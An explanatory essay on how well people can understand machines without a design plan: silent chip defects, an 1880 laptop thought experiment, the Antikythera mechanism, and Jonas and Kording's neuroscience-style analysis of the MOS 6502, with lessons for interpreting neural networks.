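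*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes checking for suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step when one appears. This worked well when the researchers deliberately inserted errors while training models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Much larger models and real defects are a harder test. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of defective GPUs at ByteDance, reports that engineers often can't tell hardware faults from software problems during training, and that the industry's standard small test programs miss defective chips.

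### How much engineers can explain about a bad chip

Meta (2022) describes two ways it tests its machines. Fleetscanner tests a machine while it is out of service, and ripple runs short tests alongside normal work. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Engineers at Meta Reveal How They Mitigate Hidden CPU Defects at Scale*, the short tests can find 70% of the corruptions in the fleet within 15 days. Finding the rest requires Fleetscanner's longer tests, which each machine goes through about every six months.

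Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service, but on one of Google's platforms, a few days of testing before machines started work found only 12% of the defective ones. The two figures measure different things. Google counted all defective machines, including those that crashed, and found about half of them by investigating crashes and other suspicious events. Alibaba counted only faults that its test programs could detect, so a chip that passed every test didn't count as faulty.

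Other methods check a program's work while it runs. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did this with one extra core and caught 87% of the errors they had inserted, or 96% with four cores. ITHICA, a method from Stanford and Google, turns ordinary programs into tests and identifies the instructions that went wrong. Semiconductor Engineering reported in May 2026 that, in trials on more than 3,000 servers, ITHICA detected 39% more defective servers than the checks built into the same tests. Its developers say their findings challenge conclusions from earlier fleet studies, so some of the patterns those studies reported may need revision.

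Once engineers can reproduce a fault, they can often test other machines for it. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) reports that after the company traced one fault and added a test for it, other machines failed that test. Tracing such a fault can take months, because the wrong result may cause visible trouble only billions of clock cycles later, in a correct program.

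Finding the physical cause is much harder. Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their makers, choosing those that seem most worth investigating. Mitra and colleagues report that the makers could not reproduce any fault in 36% of these. Another 29% failed tests that they had once passed, which suggests that the defects developed after the chips left the factory. Only 18% led to a new test that catches similar defects. For another 10%, the makers knew what their tests were missing but could not yet write one that worked. The remaining 7% were damaged in transit.

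The models engineers use to design factory tests are also often wrong about real defects. The eight tests for a ripple-carry adder assume a permanent fault whose effect depends only on the current inputs, but a real chip may fail only at a certain voltage, temperature and clock speed. Testing every combination would take far longer than the few minutes a factory can spend on each chip. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for more than 90% of the bad chips with one class of defects, the models don't account for why the tests caught them, so these detections were mostly luck.

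The reply that makers could explain the problem once they knew about it is therefore much stronger for Spectre than for these defects, because the processor design contained everything researchers needed to explain Spectre. Engineers can often identify the bad core in a defective chip, and sometimes the faulty instruction, but they usually replace the chip without learning what is physically wrong with it. Replacing the chip is enough to protect the customer's data, but it doesn't help the factory avoid making more chips with the same defect.

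## A laptop handed to nineteenth-century scientists

Engineers who can't find the physical defect in a bad chip still have its design, modern instruments and the right physics. Near the end of his 2020 exchange with Filan, Shah explained that he had been asking whether nineteenth-century scientists, who had none of these, could mechanistically understand a laptop handed to them. He added that even this wasn't a good analogy for neural networks, because it overstates the difficulty of understanding them.

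Shah gave no date and didn't work through the example, so the answer below is an estimate based on the instruments and theories of 1880, not on any published analysis. By then scientists had Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, the telegraph and good microscopes, but they wouldn't discover X-rays for another 15 years or the electron for another 17. The estimate assumes that the laptop works, has no password and can't reach the internet, and that the scientists have several identical copies, since they would certainly destroy a few.

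### Starting from the transistors

Chemists had known silicon since the 1820s, so they could identify what the processor is made of. Seeing what is on it would be much harder. In 1873 Ernst Abbe, a physicist who worked with the lens maker Carl Zeiss, showed that a light microscope can't separate details closer together than about

d = λ / (2 NA)

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. Green light has a wavelength of about 550 nanometres (billionths of a metre), and a very good lens in 1880 had an NA of about 1.25, so d is about 220 nanometres. In a recent laptop processor, neighbouring transistors can be about 50 nanometres apart. If the chip has 20 billion of them on 1.5 square centimetres, a square 220 nanometres wide holds about six. The scientists would see a blur, and better glass wouldn't help much,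 because the limit comes from the light.

A processor has more than a dozen layers of wiring above its transistors. If the scientists carefully ground these away, they would see under the microscope large areas with a regular texture, which are memory, and others that look irregular. They would also see several big regions with almost the same layout, which are the cores. This would give them a crude map of the modules, but they wouldn't know what the modules do.

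Electrical measurements would run into a similar limit. The most sensitive instrument of the time was the mirror galvanometer, which telegraph engineers used to detect faint currents in undersea cables. It takes a large fraction of a second to respond, and in one second a processor running at 3 gigahertz goes through 3 billion clock cycles, so the galvanometer would show only an average. Physicists had recorded much faster events by photographing electric sparks in a spinning mirror, down to about a millionth of a second. But that is still 3,000 clock cycles, and a signal of one volt in a buried wire makes no spark. (The quartz crystal that usually sets the pace of the clock would be less mysterious. Pierre and Jacques Curie discovered in 1880 that squeezing quartz produces an electric charge.)

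The scientists also lacked the physics of the transistor, though they had two clues. Ferdinand Braun had reported in 1874 that current passes more easily one way than the other through certain crystals, and Edwin Hall had found in 1879 that a magnet pushes a current towards one side of a conductor. But nobody could explain why silicon conducts until quantum mechanics provided a theory of electrons in crystals, around 1930. The explanation depends on impurities that no chemist in 1880 could have measured in a speck of material, since one atom of phosphorus among ten million of silicon is enough to change how the silicon conducts. Even the instruments at Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947, could not detect the phosphorus in some samples that people could smell.

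But someone can use a switch without knowing why it works. Laptops contain a few much larger transistors, which control the power supply and have metal contacts big enough for a wire. With battery cells and a galvanometer, an experimenter could find that a voltage on one contact allows a current to flow between two others. Telegraph engineers already had a device that did this, the relay, in which one current works a magnet that opens or closes the path of another. So the scientists might correctly guess that the chip consists of very small relays of some unknown kind. That would be enough to explain a logic gate, but they couldn't find out how the small switches are connected.

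### Logic and computers in 1880

The scientists would find the middle layers less strange than the transistors. George Boole had published an algebra of true and false statements in 1854, and it describes exactly what gates do. In about 1880 the American logician Charles Peirce worked out, but did not publish, that one operation such as "neither A nor B" is enough to build all the others, which is why an adder can be made from a single kind of gate. In 1886 he suggested in a letter that electrical switches could carry out logic. Engineers adopted the idea only in the 1930s, but evidently someone of Peirce's generation could think of it without ever seeing a computer.

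Charles Babbage had designed a programmable computer, the Analytical Engine, which he began in the 1830s and never finished. It had a "store" for numbers and a "mill" that did arithmetic on them. Punched cards would control it, and its next step could depend on an earlier result. Ada Lovelace's notes on the engine, published in 1843, contain a table of the steps for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a mathematical series. She also suggested that the engine might work on things other than numbers, such as musical notes, if people could express the relations between them in the right form. A scientist who had read the notes and then heard a laptop play a song would have a good idea of where to start in working out how the laptop did it.

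Babbage's engine used decimal wheels and a laptop uses bits, but telegraphy could help the scientists understand bits. In 1874, Émile Baudot had patented a telegraph that sent each letter as a pattern of five on-or-off signals. A laptop stores text in much the same way, but with longer patterns.

These ideas were available, but few people knew or valued them. In 1878 a committee of the British Association reviewed Babbage's plans and declined to recommend building the engine. Whether the scientists understood the middle layers would depend a lot on which scientists were in the group.

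### Starting from the programs

So far the scientists have only examined the laptop, but they could also use it. They would learn within an hour that it does arithmetic and stores what they type. Its help pages are in ordinary English, and most web browsers include a console for writing short programs, even without an internet connection. Once someone had learned the programming language, the scientists could run any experiment they could express as a program.

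One such experiment doesn't need a galvanometer. A scientist writes a program that does ten billion additions and times it with a pocket watch. If it takes five seconds, each addition takes half a billionth of a second. No instrument of 1880 could follow a single addition, but the machine repeats them so reliably that the scientist can work out the time for one from the total. The scientists could also find the caches by reading repeatedly from larger and larger blocks of data. The average time per read rises noticeably whenever the block becomes too big for one of the caches, so they could estimate the size of each.

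They could also change a program file one byte at a time, note what happened, and build a list of the processor's instructions. This would be tedious, and most changes would crash the program. But each result would be clear and repeatable, and the scientists could take as long as they liked.

Such experiments reveal less and less from the level of instructions down. Intel and AMD make processors that run the same programs on different circuits, so a program's results can't show which circuit produced them. Measuring how long programs take narrows the possibilities. Tim Coe could infer more about the Pentium's divider because he already knew the few methods engineers use for division, whereas scientists in 1880 had no such list.

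If somebody had saved an encyclopedia on the laptop, the scientists could read about electrons, semiconductors and the electron microscope. William Crookes was already producing beams of electrons in glass tubes in the 1870s, without knowing what they were, so a well-funded group with instructions might build a working electron microscope decades early. The scientists would then be studying an encyclopedia more than reverse engineering a machine. The encyclopedia would not contain the processor's design, however, so they would still have to trace the circuit.

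### Instruments, concepts and size

| Layer | What scientists in 1880 could do | What would stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Use them and write new ones | Very little |
| Instructions | Work out many by experiment | The lack of a manual, which would cost them years |
| Processor units | Infer a few from timing, and see some large regions of the chip | No view of the wiring, and no experience of such designs |
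| Gates | Describe any gate in Boole's algebra | No way to find out which gates are there |
| Transistors | Test a large one as a switch | Microscopes, fast instruments and quantum physics |

A lack of instruments would stop the scientists first. Ernst Ruska and Max Knoll built the first electron microscope in 1931, and nobody could record electrical signals at gigahertz speeds until decades later. Missing concepts would matter most at the physical level, because nobody had a theory of semiconductors, and in the processor units, which use later inventions such as speculative execution that Babbage never needed.

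The third obstacle is size. Even with a perfect picture of the chip, a scientist who recorded one transistor and its connections every second without a break would need about 630 years to record all 20 billion. But this is the easiest of the three obstacles to overcome with money. At the same rate, about 2,800 clerks working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, could finish in a year. Clerks on the 1880 United States census spent most of the decade tabulating answers from 50 million people, so governments did run projects of roughly this kind.

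The clerks would end up with a netlist, and somebody would have to find the adders in it. Repetition would help, because much of the chip is memory made of identical cells and the cores are nearly the same. A second working laptop would help even more, since it could search the netlist for repeated patterns, but the person writing the search program would need some idea of what to look for.

On these assumptions, the scientists could explain the laptop from its programs down to many of its instructions. Below that level, they would have only scattered facts about the processor's units and a plausible guess about its switches, so their understanding would fall well short of mechanistic transparency.

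### The Antikythera mechanism

Researchers have had to decode one real machine whose makers left no design. In 1900, sponge divers sheltering from a storm near the Greek island of Antikythera found an ancient shipwreck. They recovered a lump the size of a large dictionary, which broke apart months later in an Athens museum and revealed bronze gearwheels. In Scientific American's *An Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculation Machine Reveals New Secrets*, Tony Freeth, a mathematician who has worked on the machine for over 20 years, explains that historians had not expected such gears to appear until many centuries later. The ship sank in about 60 or 70 BC, so the machine is at least that old, and it may date from around 200 BC.

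This case reverses Shah's, because the investigators knew far more science than the makers did. Gears are also easy to understand, and only 30 survive. But according to *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Higgon and colleagues, 2021), only a third of the machine is left, in 82 corroded fragments, and nobody can turn the handle to see what it does.

Progress depended partly on instruments. For decades researchers could study only the surface. In the early 1970s Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, and Charalambos Karakalos, a radiologist, took X-rays that showed the 30 gears, but the images were flat, so gears at different depths overlapped. Michael Wright and Alan Bromley made the first three-dimensional X-ray study in 1990. In 2005 a British and Greek team used computed tomography, which combines X-ray images from many angles into a detailed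 model of the inside. In *X-ray Tomography of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Ramsey describes how his company took an 8-tonne cabinet to Greece for the scans.

The other requirement was astronomy. In 1905 and 1906 the German scholar Albert Rehm read the numbers 19, 76 and 223 on one fragment and recognised them as the lengths of astronomical cycles. Nineteen years are almost exactly 235 lunar months (from one new moon to the next), during which the Moon goes round the zodiac 254 times. Seventy-six years are four of these cycles. After 223 lunar months, a period called a Saros, very similar eclipses occur. The Babylonians knew the 19-year cycle and the Saros, and other ancient sources described them, so researchers had a list of quantities that such a machine might calculate.

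Price used the 19-year cycle to explain a set of gears. In Scientific American's *Decoding an Ancient Computer*, the first step is a 64-tooth gear that turns once a year and drives a 38-tooth gear, which therefore turns 64/38 times. Two more pairs follow, in which 48 teeth drive 24 and 127 drive 32. Together they give

64/38 × 48/24 × 127/32 = 254/19

so the last gear turns 254 times in 19 years, just as the Moon does. A gear with 127 teeth would be an odd choice for anyone who didn't need half of 254. Astronomy's *Dissecting an ancient computer* credits the mathematician Otto Neugebauer, whom Price consulted, with recognising the Moon's cycles in the tooth counts.

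A researcher working this way may choose tooth counts that fit a favourite theory, because many gears have lost part of their rim and the choice may be between 126, 127 and 128 teeth. Freeth, Bitsakis and colleagues (2006), in *Decoding the ancient Greek astronomical calculator known as the Antikythera Mechanism*, reduced this risk by measuring the surviving tooth tips in the scans and calculating which number of evenly spaced teeth fits them best. They used a similar method for the dials. From 48 surviving divisions on the lower back dial, they calculated a total of 223, the number Rehm had read on the fragment.

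Their best evidence comes from two gears with 53 teeth. Since 53 is prime, it is an awkward number to mark out on a wheel, and nobody would choose it without a reason. The Moon moves fastest when it is nearest the Earth, and the direction of its nearest and farthest points slowly turns. The Babylonians counted 239 returns to the farthest point in 223 lunar months, and the 19-year cycle has 235 lunar months. Subtracting the number of these returns each year from the number of trips round the zodiac gives the rate at which the orbit turns:

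254/19 − (239 × 235)/(223 × 19) = 477/4237

or one turn in about 8.9 years. Since 477 = 9 × 53, and 53 doesn't divide 4237, gears can reproduce this rate exactly only if at least one of them has a multiple of 53 teeth. The count therefore strongly supports the proposal that this part of the machine represented the Moon's uneven speed.

Wright had come close to the same explanation. He correctly worked out that a pin on one gear fits into a slot in another, and that the second gear alternately speeds up and slows down because their axes are about a millimetre apart. He considered whether this represented the Moon but rejected the idea, because his model mistakenly had the 223-tooth gear that carries the pair turning much too fast. In Freeth's model, that gear turns slowly because it also drives the eclipse dial.

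Researchers now largely agree about the back of the machine. *Calendars with Olympiad display and eclipse prediction on the Antikythera Mechanism* (Freeth, Jones and colleagues, 2008) reports that two astronomical cycles account for the tooth counts of all but one of the surviving gears.

### What researchers still dispute

Most of the gears for the front are missing. The 2021 reconstruction relies on inscriptions inside the fragments that describe the Sun and planets as moving on rings and give the numbers 462 for Venus and 442 for Saturn. Babylonian astronomers had an accurate cycle for Venus of 1,151 years, but 1,151 is prime, so a machine would need a gear with at least that many teeth. A cycle of 462 years is nearly as accurate, and since 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11, small gears can reproduce it. Freeth and colleagues looked for similar cycles for the other planets and fitted gears for them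 into the available space. They argue that the evidence allows very few designs. But they also added a pointer for eclipse seasons without direct physical evidence, and Freeth wrote afterwards that the team isn't certain its reconstruction is entirely correct.

*Is there something missing from the Antikythera Mechanism?*, a 2024 preprint by another group, questions the assumption that the machine was a planetarium and asks whether it instead calculated lunar and solar time.

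Researchers disagree even about a count of holes. The calendar ring on the front has a row of holes beneath it, less than a quarter of which survive. In 2006 Freeth and colleagues estimated that there were originally 365, or possibly 363 or 364, which suits a 365-day calendar. In *An improved calendar ring hole-count for the Antikythera mechanism* (2024), Woan and Bayley used newer measurements of 79 holes in six broken sections of the ring. They assumed that the holes were originally evenly spaced and that each section could have shifted. Their best estimate is 354 or 355, with a 99% probability that the number is between about 352 and 359, and they consider 365 implausible. Twelve lunar months last about 354 days, so the ring may have been a lunar calendar, an idea that Smithsonian Magazine traces to a 2020 study. Researchers also disagree about the neighbouring zodiac ring, which the 2006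 paper gave 360 divisions. Voulgaris, Mouratidis and Vossinakis rebuilt four parts of the front dial in bronze for *Reconstructing the Antikythera Mechanism's Central Front dial parts* (2025). According to Greek Reporter's *New Study Reveals How the Antikythera Mechanism Tracked Solar Motion* (2025), they concluded that the zodiac ring originally had 365 divisions.

Even a correct list of the Antikythera mechanism's gears and connections doesn't settle whether the machine worked. In *The Impact of Triangular-Toothed Gears on the Functionality of the Antikythera Mechanism*, Szigety and Arenas (2025) simulated the surviving gears with the irregular tooth positions that Mike Edmunds had measured in scans. The triangular shape of the teeth caused only small errors, but with the irregularities the gears would probably jam or slip before the Sun pointer had moved through 120 days. Either the machine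 never worked, or its gears were more accurate when new than they look today. Szigety and Arenas think it unlikely that anyone would build something so complicated that didn't work, but they warn that their result depends on several assumptions.

Ordinary mathematics could help the scientists of 1880 in some of the ways the astronomical cycles helped Price. If they somehow had a netlist, they could look for circuits that add or multiply, and check a guess against the whole truth table. Mathematics wouldn't help them recognise a branch predictor, because they would never have heard of the task it performs.

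### Access without a plan

People who study a trained neural network have the access that both groups lacked. They can read every weight and record every intermediate number while the network runs, although companies often keep the weights of their best models secret from everyone but the developers. Researchers with access can also copy the network exactly, run it twice on the same input, change one weight and see what happens, or compare copies saved during training. A person reading one weight a second would need the same 630 years to read a network of 20 billion weights, but a computer can read the file in under a minute.

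| | Laptop in 1880 | Antikythera mechanism | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can researchers see every part? | No | No, most of it is lost | Yes |
| Can they run the original? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can they copy it exactly? | No | No | Yes |
| Do they understand the smallest parts? | Only as switches | Yes | Yes, as arithmetic |
| Did a designer plan what each part does? | Yes | Yes | No |
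| Do they know what the larger parts might be for? | Sometimes | Often, from astronomy | Sometimes |

Shah was therefore right that his example overstates the difficulty in some respects. Network researchers don't have to invent a microscope or discover new physics. They wrote the program that trains the network, so they know every operation the network performs, and they can experiment without destroying their only copy. The scientists of 1880 would get stuck mainly at the gates and transistors, where network researchers have no trouble.

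But in other respects the example understates the difficulty of understanding a neural network. People designed the laptop so that other people could work on it, which was the first advantage Shah listed. Its adders are separate units because that made the engineers' work easier, and someone who finds one can look for others like it. Nothing similar in training keeps a network's functions separate unless developers add it, as Filan hoped to.

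The laptop's designers also documented what each part is for, so a modern Intel engineer could check the scientists' explanations against those documents. Nobody can check explanations of most of a trained network this way, because its developers never decided what the individual neurons should do. A researcher can test a proposed explanation by changing the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. This is much better evidence than Wright had for his gears, but it only tests explanations that somebody has already thought of.

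The missing plan matters more for some tasks than for others. If a network adds numbers or recognises dogs, researchers can look for carries or floppy ears, as Price looked for the Moon. But if it uses concepts that nobody has, as Shah feared, they may not know what to look for, like the scientists of 1880 with a branch predictor.

Researchers usually have full access to a neural network but no plan of its design, which makes it hard to tell how far access alone can take them. This is easier to tell with a chip whose design people already know, so Jonas and Kording chose the 6502.

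## One simple processor studied by chip enthusiasts and by neuroscience methods

The MOS 6502 went on sale in 1975, and versions of it ran the Apple II, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 console. Its designers laid out the circuit by hand, and according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, their paper designs are long gone. In 2009 three enthusiasts, Greg James and the brothers Barry and Brian Silverman, started Visual6502, a project to recover the circuit from the chip itself. Many programmers still knew the chip's instructions, but according to the project's *F.A.Q.*, almost nobody except the original designers understood how the physical chip carries them out. Jonas and Kording later used the project's results.

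### Recovering the circuit from photographs

James dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulfuric acid and photographed the surface of one under a microscope, in 72 pieces. He then stripped a chip down to its lowest layer and photographed that too. He traced the shapes in every layer from the photographs, by hand on a computer, between 11 November and 12 December 2009. The team had spent about two months trying to automate the tracing, but dirt and damage on the chip caused errors in the software's output, and correcting them was more work than tracing by hand.

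James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, explain that a few simple rules turn such a drawing into a circuit. For example, a strip of polysilicon (a form of silicon used for wires) forms a transistor where it crosses a conducting region of the layer below, and the strip switches the current between the region's two sides. Software applied these rules to the whole drawing and produced a netlist with 3,510 transistors. The team found eight errors among more than 20,000 components and corrected them all before finishing the drawing.

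In the slides for their talk, James and colleagues say that they did this "without having to know a thing about CPU instructions", but they had to know a good deal about how factories made chips in the 1970s. They drew one kind of connection, the buried contact, as it would have appeared in the factory's templates, because it looks different in the finished silicon. The photographs also didn't show the layer that marks out a second type of transistor, and someone who had never seen a chip of this type wouldn't have known that anything was missing. These transistors hold a wire at 1 until another transistor pulls it down to 0. Jonas and Kording report that the team used the rest of the circuit to work out where 1,018 of them had to be.

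The simulation treats each transistor as a perfect switch with no delay. In a few places a real chip's behaviour depends on electrical details that this leaves out, so the team added rules of thumb. For example, if two unpowered regions become connected, both take the value of the region with more components. To check the result, the team connected the simulated processor to a simulation of the Atari's video chip, which they had recovered in the same way, and loaded some games. In July 2010 the simulation drew a picture from Space Invaders. The first version ran at about 27 clock cycles a second, compared with about 1.2 million for the processor in a real Atari.

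So the team had a faithful description of the 6502, but like the unordered list of 72 NAND gates, it was not divided into modules, and finding them was a separate job. NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/MOS 6502* lists the photographs and the extracted circuit, and then "more interpretive material", such as notes on the timing of the chip's data paths.

### What the neuroscience methods found

Neuroscientists also hope to get a complete wiring diagram of a brain and to record all of its activity. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* why it is hard to tell whether this would help. Nobody can tell whether the data will be useful without testing the methods of analysis, which can't be done without the data. For the 6502, he and Kording had both the data and the right answer.

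"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" simulated the processor running three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as an animal's behaviour. It counted a transistor switching on as a nerve cell firing. It judged success against the account that engineering students learn of how the processor's units carry out instructions.

In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording had already tried a method that sorts cells into types by their connections. They gave a program the positions and connections of the transistors around three registers. One of the groups it found contained transistors that store bits. Two others mostly served as inverters, which turn 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires. These groups are real,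 but Jonas and Kording needed the chip's schematics to identify them. The groups also don't explain how the chip carries out an instruction. They could even mislead a biologist into looking for several physical kinds of transistor, when the chip has only one, connected in different ways.

In the 2017 study, Jonas and Kording also damaged the simulated chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether each game could still draw its first frame.

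| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Damaging some of the 186 transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, which could mislead a researcher into concluding that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". The game is a list of instructions on a cartridge, and the processor uses the same circuits for whatever instructions arrive. If damage stops only one game, that game happened to need the damaged part while it was starting up.

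An adder shows how this can happen. Suppose a damaged transistor in the second cell from the right makes the sum digit 0 instead of 1 when all three of the cell's inputs are 1, and has no other effect. Adding 11 and 6 doesn't put three 1s into that cell, so the answer is still 17. Adding 11 and 7 does, so the answer is 16 instead of 18. If only Donkey Kong adds 11 and 7 during start-up, it may be the only game that fails. The transistor is still part of an adder, and any other program that adds the same numbers with it will get the same wrong answer.

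The 1,565 transistors with no effect are just as easy to misread. Some may belong to instructions that none of the three games used while starting. Jonas and Kording also forced transistors on rather than removing them, so a transistor that was already on at every important moment would look unnecessary. They thought the test would be more informative if the experimenter also controlled the program, for example by making the processor repeat one arithmetic operation. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* raises the more general problem that damage to one part of a network can change activity in distant parts with no direct connection to it. Damaging every part in turn doesn't remove this problem.

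Another common method is to vary what an animal sees and plot how strongly a cell responds, which gives a "tuning curve". Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel in Space Invaders. A small number switched on much more often at certain brightnesses. They show five of these, none of which is directly involved in setting the brightness. They think the tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game. If the screen is brighter at one stage and the processor is also doing different work then, a transistor needed for that work will seem to respond to brightness.

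They then looked at 64 transistors together. Almost every pair was only very weakly correlated, which suggested that the transistors switched independently. But when they assumed independence to predict how many would switch on at once, the prediction was badly wrong. A group can be strongly dependent even when its pairs are only weakly correlated, as in a full adder. When the carry in is 0, the sum digit is 1 exactly when the two input digits differ. If the inputs are random, the sum digit is uncorrelated with either one, yet any two of the three digits determine the third. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairs and strong groups in nerve cells, and often assume that it reveals something about how the cells interact. But it can't reveal much about that, because it also appears in a chip whose parts interact very simply.

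A brain scanner records the average activity of many cells, so Jonas and Kording averaged the switching within several regions of the chip. Archaeology's *"Digital archaeologists" excavate the microprocessor* gives the chip's size as 4 by 3.5 millimetres, and each average covered roughly half a millimetre in every direction. The results looked like brain recordings. Each region had its own rhythms. Slow rhythms were stronger than fast ones, in roughly the proportions that some neuroscientists take as evidence that a brain keeps itself near a tipping point between order and disorder. There is little reason to think a 6502 does this. Its rhythms come from repeated activity, but their particular frequencies are a side effect of the computation.

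The same averages were also used to test which regions influence which, with a method called Granger causality. A researcher predicts a region's activity from its own past, then adds the past of a second region. If the prediction improves, the second region is said to "Granger-cause" activity in the first. The method correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero, and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers. One region's activity can help predict another's without affecting it, for example if a part that nobody recorded drives one region and then, a moment later, the other.

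The last method analyzed all 3,510 transistors at once. Software approximated their activity during Space Invaders as a sum of six patterns, each varying in strength over time. Jonas and Kording compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two patterns closely followed the two phases of the clock that sets the chip's pace, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

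This was the most impressive success, because the software found real and important signals without any information about the design. But Jonas and Kording chose six patterns because that number was the easiest to interpret, and they displayed the clearest matches out of 150 possible pairs. Without the list of known signals, they could not have told which of the six patterns mattered. Knowing that a chip has a clock, or when it writes to memory, also doesn't show what it is calculating.

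### Four ways to show that someone understands a machine

Jonas and Kording took the idea for their study from Lazebnik's *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002). Lazebnik studied apoptosis, a process in which cells destroy themselves. Researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers on it every year, and he doubted that this work was producing the kind of understanding engineers have. He imagined biologists shooting many identical radios with small metal particles and recording which damaged parts go with which faults. Jonas and Kording take his criterion for understanding a system to be the ability to fix a broken one.

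In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) prefers reproduction as the test of understanding. In his story, one scientist puts electrodes on a computer's motherboard and another measures the heat from each part. A third pushes a fine electrode into the maths unit and decides it must be a "number representation area". A fourth studies a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. The heat researchers compare 25 working computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, and learn to diagnose the fault in other machines. Brown thinks they still don't understand the computer, because they couldn't recreate what it does from what they know.

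So Brown's scientists could pass a version of Lazebnik's test by finding a broken disk controller and replacing it. When Nicely traced the Pentium's wrong answers to its floating-point unit, he did not know what was wrong inside the unit. How much understanding a repair shows depends on the size of the part replaced.

Visual6502 shows that being able to reproduce a machine isn't enough to understand it either. Brown writes that an engineer who traces a radio's components and draws the circuit diagram has understood how it works and can reproduce it. That is reasonable for a radio, which has few enough parts for an engineer to read the diagram. The Visual6502 team traced the components of a processor and say that someone could make a chip from the result, but they didn't learn from the tracing how the chip adds two numbers.

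People can also mean different things by reproducing a machine. In *Modern Alchemy* (2025), Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that reverse engineering can be done by more than one method. Europeans spent centuries trying to make Chinese porcelain, and could judge each attempt by whether the material had the right properties, such as whiteness and translucency. Guest and colleagues call a match in these properties structural equivalence. The Soviet Union and its allies began copying IBM's System/360 computers in 1967 and produced their first machine in 1971. They wanted machines that would run the same programs and give the same outputs, which is functional equivalence. The circuits were often different, and one model, the ES-1040, combined several features that no single IBM model had.

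A functional copy shows that its makers have a good understanding of what the original does, but not of how its circuits do it. The same is true of the emulators that let people play old Atari games on modern computers. Programmers usually write these from documents about the chip, and an emulator doesn't need parts that correspond to the 6502's wires or transistors.

Guest and colleagues consider the two kinds of reverse engineering incompatible, and object when neuroscientists treat similar structure as evidence that two systems compute in the same way. Their objection applies to the resemblance between the chip's rhythms and the brain's. However, Visual6502 doesn't fit neatly into either kind, because the team copied a computer's structure wire by wire and got its function as a result. Guest and colleagues quote an engineer, Michael Rekoff, who wrote in 1985 that a microprocessor probably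 couldn't be reproduced from specimens, but that was too pessimistic for a chip as small as the 6502.

Jonas and Kording mention a third criterion, replacement. Someone understands a part if they can describe its inputs, its outputs and what it does between them accurately enough to build a substitute. This is reproduction for one module at a time, so they must know where the module begins and ends, which an unordered netlist doesn't show. The substitute may still work differently inside, as a faster kind of adder would.

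Jonas and Kording's fourth criterion is to understand a system at all three of the levels that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished for systems that process information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the method it uses, and the implementation level is the physical machinery. For example, an adder solves the problem of addition by going through the columns from right to left and carrying where necessary, and its machinery is an arrangement of gates. Marr's levels differ from the layers of a computer, because an engineer can study any one layer at all three levels.

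| Criterion | What someone must be able to do | Is the 6502's netlist enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Find a fault and correct it | Yes for a broken transistor, by comparing the chip with the simulation, but not for a mistake in the design |
| Replacement | Build a substitute for one part | Only after somebody finds the part |
| Reproduction | Make a working copy | Yes |
| Marr's levels | Explain the problem, the method and the machinery | Only for the machinery |

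Marr's criterion comes closest to mechanistic transparency, since it is the only one of the four that requires an account of the method. It is also the hardest to apply, because it includes no test of whether an explanation is good enough. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, consider it too vague and propose a stricter form of repair, in which an investigator should be able to name the smallest set of changes that would make the system behave in a requested new way. The investigator must work from a short summary of the system, which rules out storing a complete simulation and trying every possible change. Swapping a whole disk controller would probably fail this test, because a much smaller change might do.

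Gurushankar and Grover also prove that no computer program can meet their requirement for every possible system. The proof uses Rice's theorem, which states that no program can always correctly decide whether what another program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof doesn't rule out success with a particular machine, and Gurushankar and Grover work through several small examples in which an investigator can meet the requirement.

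### Was the experiment fair?

Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT before he and Kording published it. According to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, some of the audience loved it, and others told him he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man.

One weakness of the study is that nobody played the games. The simulation was too slow, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware, so Jonas and Kording mostly observed a processor starting up. They admit that their data therefore miss many of its activities. Playing the games would have changed the counts of transistors whose damage stops a game, since a fault that does no harm in the first frame may stop the game later. It probably wouldn't have made the counts easier to interpret, because a game in progress uses even more parts of the chip at once.

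The researchers could have written their own simple test programs, but chose not to because biologists can't load a program into a brain. The study therefore tests neuroscience as people practised it, and is weaker evidence of how much someone with full control over a chip could learn about it. The scientists of 1880, who could write programs for their laptop and time them, might have learned more about the 6502's instructions than the researchers did with these methods.

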